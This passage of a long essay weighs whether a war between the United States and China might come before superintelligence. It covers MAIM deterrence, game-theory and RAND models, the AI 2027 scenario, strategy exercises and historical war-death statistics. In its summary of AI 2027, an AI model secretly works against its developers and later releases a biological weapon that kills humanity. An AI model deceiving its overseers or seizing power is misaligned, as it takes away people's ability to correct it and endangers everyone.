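War becomes likely if the first two claims are true and the last one is false. Suppose, again using invented figures, that each claim has a 70 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are. The chance that all three are true, and that the United States gives up its bid, is about 34 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The chance that China acts and the United States presses on is about 15 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3). So a person can find MAIM fairly convincing and still think it carries a considerable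 risk of war.

*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the proposal with a checklist for successful deterrence. A state that wants to deter another must be able to say clearly what it forbids, have a believable ability and will to carry out its threat, and threaten harm that outweighs what the other side hopes to gain. MIRI finds that the proposal never defines precisely which AI projects are forbidden. During the Cold War, a government knew whether it had launched a missile, but an AI company that trains a somewhat larger model might not know that a foreign government regards this as a bid for domination.

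*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND analyst, criticises MAIM more harshly. It argues that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also considers the doctrine profoundly destabilising. A country that expects sabotage has a reason to hurry, because once it has superintelligence it may be able to block the attack. MAIM could then encourage the race it is meant to prevent.

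### Whether racing is a trap

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption, but they argue that if both are true, China and Russia would rationally see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it succeeded.

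They describe three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and find a problem with each. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no reason to race them. It might hide the project, but one this large would be visible in its energy use, supply chains and staff. Or China might hold off attacking because it expected to win, but that would require such a close race that neither country could spare any time for safety. Rivals will also keep up if they can steal the research by spying, and will have more reason to attack if they cannot.

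The two authors use game theory to argue that states could still cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma instead, in which each country wants to hold back as long as it believes the other will. In their example, a country receives these payoffs:

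| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

Let *q* be the probability that the other country holds back. Holding back is worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *q* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent, so each country needs only a little trust in the other. But this result depends on the low value of 2 for winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9, *q* would have to be above 50 per cent. If it were worth 12, racing would always be better and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

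Katzke and Futerman choose the low value because they think the winner might lose control of its superintelligence, fight a war or destroy its own democracy. A president who thought American engineers could control superintelligence would choose a higher value. Their example also shows how distrust could start a race. The United States would build a superintelligence if it saw a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it but a 20 per cent chance that China would otherwise build one first.

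Two RAND studies reach more pessimistic results than *The Manhattan Trap*. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal pace of development and a faster one that diverts resources from reducing risk. When the countries value being first more than they fear the risks, both are likely to speed up. They may speed up even if they fear the risks more, but cooperation is then more stable. Neither country can attack the other in this model, so it shows only how they might create the sudden shift in power that makes an attack tempting.

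*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) allows attacks in its games. In the first game, the United States and China would gain the most economic growth by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. The rivalry becomes more unstable when Root adds "wonder weapons" or lets either side strike first. Repeating the game also makes the rivalry more unstable, although repetition can help players cooperate in other prisoner's dilemmas because each can punish the other later. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes dangers to both countries that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

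Rendall and colleagues fall between MAIM's proponents and the RAND sceptics. They do not rule out preventive war, but they observe that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Sarah Kreps is more optimistic about speed, arguing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development of AGI could make relations between the powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her among scholars who think AGI could reduce wars that begin from misjudgement. But the danger of preventive attack comes during the transition, before that benefit would arrive.

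### Belief among leaders

Leaders will not fight over superintelligence if they regard it as science fiction. Some evidence suggests that American officials take AI more seriously than that. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended an effort like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But a president can want to win a race for markets and prestige without believing that the loser will be disarmed. Katzke and Futerman wrote in December 2024 that the case for racing to superintelligence had not yet significantly changed American military or industrial policy.

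Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, points out in *Import AI 430* that persuading leaders that superintelligence is dangerous could itself make war more likely. He says most people would think it crazy not to inform policymakers, but the RAND findings make him hesitate. A government that understands the danger can prepare for it and negotiate, but it can also start planning to bomb data centres.

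Whether leaders attack also depends on which danger they believe in. Leaders who think superintelligence will obey whoever builds it have a reason to stop the rival and continue their own work. Those who think nobody could control it might still attack, but they would also have a reason to stop their own work and could propose that both sides stop. Provided both governments accept them, warnings about loss of control should therefore be less likely to cause a war than warnings about foreign domination.

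Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, we cannot conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues answer that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and give viruses before modern medicine as an example. They are right about that, but generals still need to explain to a president what they are attacking and why it cannot wait, and vague fears are a poor basis for that explanation.

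### Watching a rival's progress

The RAND essay argues that intelligence about a rival's AI would probably never be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be very hard to hide. These views can both be right, because satellite images can show a data centre and its power supply but not whether the model inside has just made a discovery that speeds up its own development.

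Poor intelligence could cause a war by leading a government to attack a rival that was not close to building superintelligence. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. The intelligence service has a warning system that goes off in 80 per cent of real cases and 20 per cent of harmless ones. A warning raises the chance that the danger is real to about 31 per cent (0.08 ÷ 0.26), so it is still more likely to be false than true. But with a 50 per cent chance of success and the same 10 per cent risk of escalation as before, the left-hand side of the formula rises from 5 to about 15, and the leader attacks.

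Better evidence may also come too late. Early in a rival's programme, a strike might work well, but few leaders would see a reason for it. Near the end, the threat might be plain, but the rival's AI might be able to stop the attack. With invented figures again, an early strike might combine a belief of 10 per cent with a 70 per cent chance of success, which gives 7 on the left-hand side. A late strike might combine 90 per cent with 5 per cent, which gives 4.5, and one in between might combine 40 per cent with 50 per cent, which gives 20. The risk of an attack would then be greatest in the middle, and how long that period lasted would depend on how fast AI was improving. If AI improved slowly, an attack would look worthwhile for years. An intelligence explosion might leave governments only a few weeks to plan an attack on a nuclear power.

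### Targets and retaliation

Israel destroyed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor with a single air raid in 1981. An attack on a leading AI programme would have to hit data centres spread across a continent, and the people, designs and trained models could survive it. However, the attacker might only need to slow the rival down, which is easier than ending the programme.

Suppose a country has 100 equal data centres and an enemy destroys 60 of them. A training run that would have taken six months on all 100 would take fifteen on the remaining 40. If the country could double its remaining capacity every year, it would be back where it started after about sixteen months. Such a delay could be very valuable to an attacker one year behind but almost useless to one five years behind. The attack could also persuade the victim to move its work underground and put the armed forces in charge. The attacker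 would then face a more determined rival that was harder to watch.

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt that the United States or China would attack the other to stop it from building superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman reply that an attacker might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. They add that non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because these seem less likely to provoke full retaliation. China's official policy of never using nuclear weapons first would not rule out a conventional strike. But a government under attack might not know whether the missiles heading for its data centres carried nuclear warheads, or whether its command centres were next.

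The motive for an attack also depends on whether nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence. A country whose submarines could still retaliate against an enemy with superintelligence would have much less to fear from falling behind. If they couldn't, the country would have to act while its nuclear threat still worked. Fearon's argument that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces is therefore a reason to expect peace only if defence ministries believe it.

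### Reducing the danger

A country with a strong lead could show restraint to try to convince its rivals that their governments would survive even if it reached superintelligence first. It might, for example, let foreign inspectors see what it was using its AI for, or refuse to build systems for hunting its rivals' missile submarines. In the formula, restraint reduces the loss that the rival expects. A rival facing the leader in the last row of the table would still have reason to attack unless that loss fell from 100 to below about 24.

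The commitment problem also limits how much a government can reassure a rival through restraint. The government can show that it is behaving well now, but the rival worries about how it will behave once nobody can punish it. The next president might reverse the policy, and software could be changed days after inspectors approved it. Restraint is more convincing when it requires a sacrifice and is hard to undo. A country that gave up part of its lead would reassure its rival more than one that issued a statement, but it would risk being overtaken.

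In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prepare to withstand whatever happens in the AI race, rather than try to win it or slow it down. Their plan would make the American AI industry harder to disable and develop defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Both measures should make a preventive attack less attractive, because an enemy's attack would be less likely to succeed and the United States would have less to fear from the enemy's progress. But MAIM requires each country's AI projects to remain easy to sabotage, so countries cannot fully follow both plans. A rival might also see hardened data centres as preparation for a bid for domination.

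Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement not to build superintelligence, with inspections to check that each side complies. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and that inspections have worked in similar conditions before. This looks doubtful in 2026, because the companies nearest to superintelligence develop their most advanced systems with much the same chips and methods they use for commercial products, so an inspector who found a huge data centre would still have to find out what it was for.

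One draft treaty to forestall superintelligence goes further by permitting force, in Article XII, against a state that is building it. The drafters think the alternative is worse, though they accept that their plan would give up some benefits of AI and America's lead in the field. They also accept that inspections could leak secrets and that the treaty could open some paths to authoritarian rule.

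The threat of force could make the treaty more effective. A government would be less tempted to cheat if it expected the other great powers to act together, and it would know the rules in advance, which MAIM does not guarantee. But if the cheating government had nuclear weapons, the members would face the same choice as the leader in the formula. If they did nothing, other countries would stop taking the treaty seriously. If they attacked and the war spread, that war would differ from the others in this section because the attackers would have given up superintelligence themselves.

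## Written scenarios and strategy exercises

Strategic arguments explain why a government might attack a rival's AI programme, but they leave out most of what would happen in the months before the attack. Someone writing a scenario has to decide what each government knows during those months, when it learns it and what else it could do. In a strategy exercise, people playing officials make these decisions. Either method can expose a weak argument. For example, an analyst who thinks China would bomb American data centres might find, while writing a scenario, that Chinese leaders learn of the danger too late or prefer to act against Taiwan.

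Written scenarios and strategy exercises cannot measure how likely a major war is. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote five scenarios for advanced AI, from a plateau in capabilities to a rapid takeoff. They use the scenarios to clarify what follows from different assumptions, and do not predict that any of them will happen. Detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance of happening (0.8¹⁰). But the same war could also come about through different steps, so it may be much more likely than any single account of it.

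### A war after the singularity fails

In his 2007 talk, Vinge imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which engineers never learn to write software good enough to exploit powerful hardware. Huge projects fail so badly that no amount of money can disguise it. A bug in a fully automatic air traffic system might bring a dozen aircraft to the same point at the same time. Customers stop paying for faster chips that nobody can use well, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails although no physical barrier is in sight. Vinge pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their old people's homes, asking where the singularity is.

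Vinge then sketched three futures that could follow. In "A Return to MADness", nations under growing environmental stress go back to mutually assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. One "bad afternoon" they use the weapons, and humanity is reduced to Stone Age conditions and gradually dies out. The Long Now Foundation's summary of Vinge's talk adds that a singularity might have cured the environmental stress.

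Vinge's scenario reverses de Garis's order. De Garis's Terrans fight because they see artilects coming, whereas Vinge's nations fight after superhuman machines have failed to arrive, partly because they lack the help such machines might have given. Fear of the singularity plays no part in the war. Bad software has already prevented the singularity, and human extinction makes that failure permanent.

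Vinge still expected a singularity, and among the futures without one he thought "The Wheel of Time" the most probable. In this scenario, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers, and archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" salvage lost tools. A nuclear war could delay advanced technology without ending it, though Vinge admitted that we know almost nothing about how long a recovery would take. The remaining future, "The Golden Age", is peaceful, with a population of about three billion.

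Vinge's premise about software looks much weaker in late 2026, when AI does a large share of the work of building AI, but his fear of nuclear war did not depend on that premise. Six years after the talk, the website Edge asked what people should worry about, and Vinge (2013) answered in *MADness* that they should worry about war between great nations. He judged such a war both likely in the next few decades and capable of destroying civilisation.

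Vinge found mutually assured destruction more frightening than weapons of mass destruction becoming cheap enough for a few vandals to use, though many people worry more about the vandals. His reason was that hundreds of thousands of the most creative people in the richest societies work on making a war unsurvivable for both sides. In the most extreme case, their weapons must react faster than anyone can think. He credited luck more than wisdom for humanity's survival of the twentieth century, and he urged people to study how the First World War began and whether small allies could again draw in large ones.

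In Vinge's 2013 essay, the war would come first. He hoped that if humanity avoids blowing itself up, it will have time to create things with unimaginable benefits. He does not use the word "singularity" there, but what he hopes for closely resembles one. Such a war could therefore prevent a singularity even if nobody had ever feared one.

### *AI 2027*

The best-known recent scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), centers on a race between the United States and China rather than on failed software, as Vinge's did. *AI 2027* tells the story almost month by month, drawing on trends in computing, feedback from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their task impossible but still worth attempting, and compare it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They have since explained that 2027 was their single most likely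 year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

In the story, an American company, OpenBrain, leads the AI race and a Chinese company, DeepCent, follows. The Chinese leader commits to the race in mid-2026, begins to nationalise AI research and gathers chips at the Tianwan nuclear power station. Some party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but these do little immediate damage because the Chinese have cut the Tianwan site off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces into position around Taiwan.

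By August, AI does most AI research, and officials in Washington wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". The White House asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort. In Beijing, doves suggest another theft, while hawks want to act against Taiwan, which still makes more than 80 per cent of America's AI chips. China would like an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

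China is only two months behind at this point, a gap that has hardly changed in calendar time but now represents a far larger lead in knowledge. In January 2027, OpenBrain's AI triples the pace of its algorithmic research, so two months of work equal six months at the ordinary human pace. By September, the AI multiplies the pace by about fifty, and two months equal more than eight years. Theorists of preventive war consider this kind of large, fast shift in power the most dangerous.

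Nobody bombs a data centre before the story splits into its two endings. In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that their newest model is working against them, and in October a committee of company and government representatives considers a pause. Opponents argue that a pause would give up the American lead unless the government could negotiate a last-minute treaty or sabotage DeepCent, probably with physical strikes. Both options "seem extreme and unlikely". The United States holds back from an attack at this point because it is ahead and can keep racing, not because a president fears nuclear retaliation.

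The committee then votes, and the scenario has an ending for each result. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The government spreads AI through the armed forces and rapidly builds robots, until the AI releases a biological weapon that kills everyone. The killing comes after the singularity, so it does not support a forecast that war comes first. In the slowdown ending, the United States combines its AI projects and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee. China's superintelligence is weaker and has its own goals, and the American side makes a deal that gives it resources in deep space. Neither ending includes a great-power war that prevents superintelligence, but fear of China contributes to the disaster in the race ending by helping the AI's supporters dismiss warnings.

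Kokotajlo and colleagues conclude that without a deal, the country that is behind may go to war rather than effectively surrender. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in livelier prose, says China might consider striking American data centres if America were on track to reach superintelligence three months before China did. He also sees an opportunity for a deal if everybody understands the situation early enough.

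In the story, more than half of DeepCent's computing power is at Tianwan, so an American attack on that one site could cripple China's programme. China has more reason to attack but would face a harder task, because American companies own 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and do not keep it all in one place. An American attack would also be risky, because Tianwan is the largest nuclear power station in the world. Bombing it could spread radioactive material, and China might not treat the attack as limited.

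### Wars that do not start with AI

The scenario's critics have pointed out that a war could come before advanced AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, for not mentioning possible conflict in its overall forecasts. It also cites a scenario in which China does not blockade Taiwan until 2034, and then only in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI. It argues that forecasters may reasonably leave out outside shocks, but should tell readers so and ideally estimate how likely the shocks are.

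*AI 2027 versus World War 2027* describes a scenario in which a war over Taiwan joins the wars over Ukraine and Iran. Russia and China coordinate against the United States, which is constrained by its commitments in Europe and the Middle East. The United States has already moved missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf, a kind of detail that scenarios about data centres tend to leave out. China's claim to Taiwan would give it a reason to fight even if nobody expected superintelligence.

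Scenarios that make similar assumptions about how fast AI will improve can still differ on whether governments will fight. *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* keeps most of the technical assumptions of *AI 2027* but begins with an escalating trade war and American isolationism in 2025. Its author offers it as proof that the original outcome is not inevitable, and warns that "optimistic" is partly a joke because much of what happens is horrific.

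### What makes the country behind attack

In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), Amadori and colleagues try to work out what governments would do in general, instead of telling one story. They assume that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI and that access to AI determines who holds power. They focus on a world in which AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research. The best AI then also improves fastest, so the leader pulls further ahead until it can overpower everyone else.

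On these assumptions, the race ends when a country wins, people lose control of the AI, or a country that is behind attacks and starts a war between major powers. War becomes likely if AI research is highly predictable or if rivals can easily see the leader's work, because a country that is behind would at some point realise that waiting means total defeat, and would probably try to disable the leader's programme by force. If progress is hard to predict and the leader hides it well, rivals may never recognise that point, and the race continues until a country wins or people lose control of the AI.

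An arms control treaty needs inspectors, but inspectors would also show a country exactly how far behind it was. That would reassure it if the leading country had stopped, and alarm it if the leading country was cheating or the treaty was about to collapse. A leading country that feared attack would have a reason to hide its progress, which would make a treaty harder to negotiate.

Automated research is not enough to support the claim that the leader's advantage can only grow. If one country's AI is 20 per cent more capable than another's, on some scale that allows the comparison, and both countries double their capabilities every year, the leader will always be 20 per cent, or about three months, ahead. Its percentage lead will grow only if progress is self-reinforcing, so that better AI makes capabilities double faster. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI research had not reached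 that point as of September 2026. Without self-reinforcing progress, a country that was behind would have less reason to think that its last chance was passing.

Amadori and colleagues find the future harder to predict if AI stops improving before it automates research, but they warn that weaker AI could still produce weapons that undermine mutually assured destruction. They see little hope for middle powers in a full AI race. A middle power could ally itself with a superpower, but this would help only if the superpower won, kept control of its AI and avoided a devastating war.

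Amadori and colleagues expect the country that is behind to attack, while Burdette and Demelash think a country that already has AGI is more likely to strike. Amadori and colleagues assume that the lagging country can know almost as much about the technology as its owner, by watching or extrapolating. The disagreement is largely about intelligence gathering, and better spying could make an attack by the lagging country more likely.

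### A proposal to rehearse an attack

Policy researchers, as well as novelists and forecasters, now consider military action against a rival's AI programme. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a study by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. The study recommends that American policymakers use an exercise to work out in what circumstances, and how, they would try to prevent China from building AGI. Stokes also wants the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

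Stokes went further at an online event, saying that American agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, which could include strikes on Chinese data centres. In *AI 2027*, the White House asks the Pentagon for plans to attack Chinese data centres in August 2027. Stokes made his proposal a year before that date, though it was advice from a think tank rather than an order from the president.

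*AI 2027* expresses much more confidence than Stokes that AGI would decide the contest. Stokes argues that a country would still have to turn AGI into wealth, weapons and influence at a reasonable cost, and that this might sometimes be unworkable. If the process were slow, a rival would have time to adapt and less reason to launch a preventive attack, although Stokes still wants the government to rehearse one.

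Stokes divides the future into four phases: the United States and China both pursue AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it alone, and both have it. A preventive attack would be most tempting when a rival was about to reach AGI. But Stokes warns that AGI may arrive gradually or undetected, making the phases hard to tell apart. An American president might then have to decide on an attack without knowing whether China was months from AGI, years from it, or already had it.

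The study also gives reasons to doubt that China is in the race that *AI 2027* describes. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and might never do so. In the scenario, by contrast, China's leader commits fully to the race in mid-2026. Diplomacy has also gone better than in the scenario. American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

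Stokes acknowledges that the push towards AGI could raise the risk of military conflict, and he recommends diplomacy along with his other measures. But these measures could work against each other. If Chinese officials learned that the United States was rehearsing attacks on their data centres, they might spread their computers across more sites or decide that conflict was inevitable. Burdette and Demelash list the belief that conflict is inevitable among the main factors that could make a preventive attack more likely.

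### What players do

In a strategy exercise, players make some of the choices that a scenario's writer would otherwise make. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a board game about the race to advanced AI. Typically, four teams play governments, such as China and the United States, and technology companies. The game's developers report that the firms usually end up racing, and that they emphasise safety to governments but often neglect it internally.

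In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The developers say this concern has grown over time. These players behave much as Amadori and colleagues predict, though they try to prevent the use of the technology and not necessarily its invention. Force does not reliably end the race. The developers have found that disrupting the chip supply slows AI in the game but does not stop it.

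War sometimes breaks out in these exercises, but that cannot be turned into a probability of war, and a game could make war look either more or less likely than it is. Players can order a missile strike knowing that nobody will die. If the rules treat superintelligence as final victory, a team that is about to lose also has little reason to hold back. However, players do not feel the panic and exhaustion of a real crisis, and they may know more about the dangers of AI than a typical cabinet does, which could make war look less likely.

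RAND runs a larger programme of exercises called "Day After AGI", in which players act as the American president's senior national security advisers. Girven, of RAND, reports 52 sessions over about a year, using nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. The two-hour sessions total more than 1,400 player hours, or around 13 players per session.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a scenario called "Two Moonshots", in which the players have to respond to an AI crisis that is also a sign of larger changes to come. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion as the group works out what the crisis means for the United States. RAND used the same general format for "Robot Insurgency", which it ran four times.

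These exercises can show whether American advisers would agree on the facts and which responses they would favour. They are less useful for judging whether a strike would lead to a major war, because the players recommend a policy for one government. Intelligence Rising, by contrast, has a team that can retaliate. An exercise to estimate the risk of war would need people playing China who could surprise the Americans and who, preferably, knew how Chinese leaders make decisions.

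Even if an exercise led to war exactly as often as the real crisis would, estimating the chance of war would take many more runs. If four runs all ended peacefully, the true chance could still be about 50 per cent, because four peaceful results in a row would then happen about one time in sixteen. Even after 25 peaceful runs, a chance of 11 per cent would remain plausible. RAND has held far more than 25 sessions, but they cover nine different crises, with an average of fewer than six sessions each.

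Workshops that only list dangers provide even less information about likelihood. *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a Canadian workshop whose participants included global war among the risks of faster competition between AI superpowers. They also listed global tyranny, attacks by rogue actors and the decline of countries that adopt AI too slowly. Governments may need to prepare for all of these, but war's inclusion on the list is not evidence that it is more likely than the others.

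### Who attacks, and whether AI stops

The scenarios and exercises differ most over who attacks.

| Scenario or exercise | Who attacks | What triggers it | Does AI development stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge's "Return to MADness" | Nuclear powers in general | A renewed stand-off under environmental stress | It had already stalled, and never resumes |
| *AI 2027*, before the endings divide | The United States, by cyberattack only | China's theft of an American model | No |
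| War in the model by Amadori and colleagues | A country that is behind | Its realisation that waiting means total defeat | The attacker aims to stop the leader's programme |
| The intervention that CNAS wants to rehearse | The United States | China's approach to AGI | China's would, if the attack worked |
| Intelligence Rising | Governments that are behind, sometimes | The leader's plan to deploy transformative AI | The attackers aim to prevent deployment |

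Only Vinge describes a war that ends advanced technology everywhere, and AI does not cause that war. In the other cases, the attacker wants to stop a rival and may keep its own laboratories running, so war would prevent the singularity only if it spread far enough to ruin both countries.

The similarities between the AI scenarios are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the scenarios assume a two-country race for a technology that could give the winner overwhelming power. If that assumption is wrong, the scenarios that share it will all be wrong. *AI 2027* also drew on tabletop exercises, so its agreement with such exercises is not independent confirmation.

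None of these scenarios and exercises describes the war that de Garis predicted. *AI 2027* comes closest, because the public in its story intensely dislikes AI. Ten thousand people protest in Washington, and a year later, after a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest model may be out of control, 20 per cent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. The government responds by tightening its control over OpenBrain, and the opponents of AI do not raise an army.

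## The historical record: deadly wars, preventive attacks and resistance to technology

De Garis gets his figure of billions of deaths by extending a graph of deaths in past wars to the late 21st century. The graph shows 1 million dead in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. He thinks any major war in the late 21st century would kill billions, whatever its cause, because weapons will have improved so much. His forecast therefore doesn't require the Terrans to be unusually cruel, but it does depend on the trend continuing.

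### Extending the graph

If the death toll of major wars grows by the same percentage every year, from 1 million in 1810 to 70 million in 1942, it doubles about every 21 years and reaches about 6 billion in 2080. The United Nations expects the world to have about ten billion people by then, so such a war would kill more than half of humanity. The projected toll passes ten billion in about 2096, after which it would exceed the number of people alive.

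The graph's first figure, 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, is too low. Historians' estimates generally run from about 3 to 6 million, including civilians. One million is closer to the losses of the French armies alone, whereas the graph's figure for the Second World War plainly includes civilians. If the line starts from 5 million instead, it reaches about 1.1 billion deaths in 2080, which would still be a gigadeath war but is four fifths lower than the original projection.

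The graph also omits the Taiping war, which a religious movement fought against the Chinese government from 1850 to 1864. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel's *After the Hemoclysm* cites estimates of tens of millions of deaths, although only about 100,000 soldiers died in battle. If 20 million people died, the death toll matched the one de Garis gives for the First World War, which was fought half a century later with much more advanced weapons. Hunger and disease probably caused most of the Taiping deaths.

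The line fits even worse after 1945. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, in a war that killed perhaps 3 million people. The original line gives nearly 100 million deaths for a major war in those years, and more than 600 million for one in 2010. No war since 1945 has killed anywhere near 100 million people.

| Wars used to draw the line | Deaths in 2080 |
|---|---|
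| Napoleonic (1 million) and Second World War (70 million) | 5.9 billion |
| Napoleonic (5 million) and Second World War (70 million) | 1.1 billion |
| Taiping (20 million) and Second World War (70 million) | 0.5 billion |
| Napoleonic (5 million), Taiping (20 million), both world wars (20 and 70 million) and Korean (3 million) | 32 million |

The figure of 32 million comes from the best-fitting line through all five wars. It is no more reliable than the figure of 6 billion, because the choice of five wars is also arbitrary and a line through so few wars can produce almost any estimate for 2080.

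Some researchers prefer to measure deaths as a share of the world's population. This does not weaken de Garis's argument if the graph starts with the Napoleonic Wars, which killed about 0.5 per cent of humanity, assuming a toll of 5 million. The Second World War killed about 3.2 per cent, and extending that rise gives about 2 billion deaths in 2080. Over a longer period, the upward trend disappears. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015), the deadliest conflict by this measure is the collapse of China into the Three Kingdoms, which killed about 19 per cent of the people then alive. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed about 5 per cent.

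These early figures are very uncertain. Cirillo and Taleb point out that historians estimated the toll of the An Lushan rebellion partly from tax records, and that the rebellion may have reduced the number of tax collectors as well as taxpayers. The true toll could be a tenth of the usual estimate of 13 million. Even so, a war that killed 6 billion of ten billion people would kill about three times the largest share of the population on record. It would also kill more than forty times as many people as all the wars between 1500 and 1990, which caused over 140 million deaths according to *Environmental Health*, a review of threats to human health.

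A better argument for expecting a gigadeath war would start from the destructive power of weapons. *Environmental Health* describes studies in which about 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, less than 1 per cent of the world's stockpile, start fires that cool the climate and damage harvests for up to ten years. If a small nuclear war could cause widespread food shortages, a large one could plausibly kill billions. But a war's death toll also depends on whether countries use the weapons they have. The United States had nuclear weapons throughout the Korean War and did not use them.

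### What statisticians have found

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) collected figures on what he called deadly quarrels. He concluded that the chance of a new war is the same every year, however long peace has lasted, and that the sizes of wars follow a power law. Under a power law, small wars are very common, large ones are rare, and enormous ones are less rare than most people would guess.

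Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, shows how strange a power law is by imagining that the heights of Americans follow one but keep their present average. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured a few thousand Americans at random would probably have no idea that the giant existed.

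Clauset, a computer scientist, tested Richardson's claims on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars were consistent with a constant annual chance of a new war. The power law held for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Its exponent of 1.53 means that wars become about 3.4 times as rare (10⁰·⁵³) with each tenfold increase in the minimum number of deaths.

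Clauset then asked whether the period since the Second World War has been unusually peaceful. He counted wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths as large. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. In his simulations, in which the risk of war never changes, a 64-year period had five or fewer large wars 62 per cent of the time. The years since 1945 could therefore be an ordinary quiet spell. In the same simulations, the chance of another war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War was 43 per cent per century, and such wars occurred about once every 161 years.

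These results weaken de Garis's graph in another way. If the sizes of three wars come independently from the same unchanging distribution, the wars will occur in order of increasing size one time in six. If that distribution is a power law, the largest may be many times as deadly as the smallest. Three rising points are therefore poor evidence of a trend, especially if someone has picked them out of dozens of wars.

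Cirillo and Taleb studied a much longer period, covering 565 conflicts since the first century that each killed more than 3,000 people. They found no trend in the number of large wars over the last 500 years. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came about 93 years apart on average, and those that killed at least 50 million about 345 years apart. So 60 or 70 years without a conflict that kills 5 million people does not prove that the danger has passed.

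Their study also shows why averages from past wars can mislead. Under the power law that fits their data best, the average death toll would be infinite, because the rarest wars would be so large. A war cannot kill more people than there are, so Cirillo and Taleb included that limit in their calculations. For conflicts above 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's population, the recorded average is about 18 million, but they estimate that the true average is about 37 million because it accounts for huge wars that could happen but haven't yet.

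### How likely a war of a billion deaths would be

A future war could be deadlier than any on record. According to the Mershon Center at Ohio State University, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller calculated that a war that has caused 1,000 battle deaths has a 2 per cent chance of becoming as devastating to combatants as the First World War, and about a 1 per cent chance of surpassing every international war of the last two centuries.

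Steven Pinker, the psychologist who wrote *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, objects to treating every conflict as equally likely to escalate. He told National Geographic that firing cruise missiles at Sudan, as the United States did in 1998, was far less likely to escalate than invading Iraq in 2003. A fight between the United States and China would presumably be among the conflicts most likely to escalate, so Braumoeller's average of 1 per cent across all kinds of war may be much too low for it.

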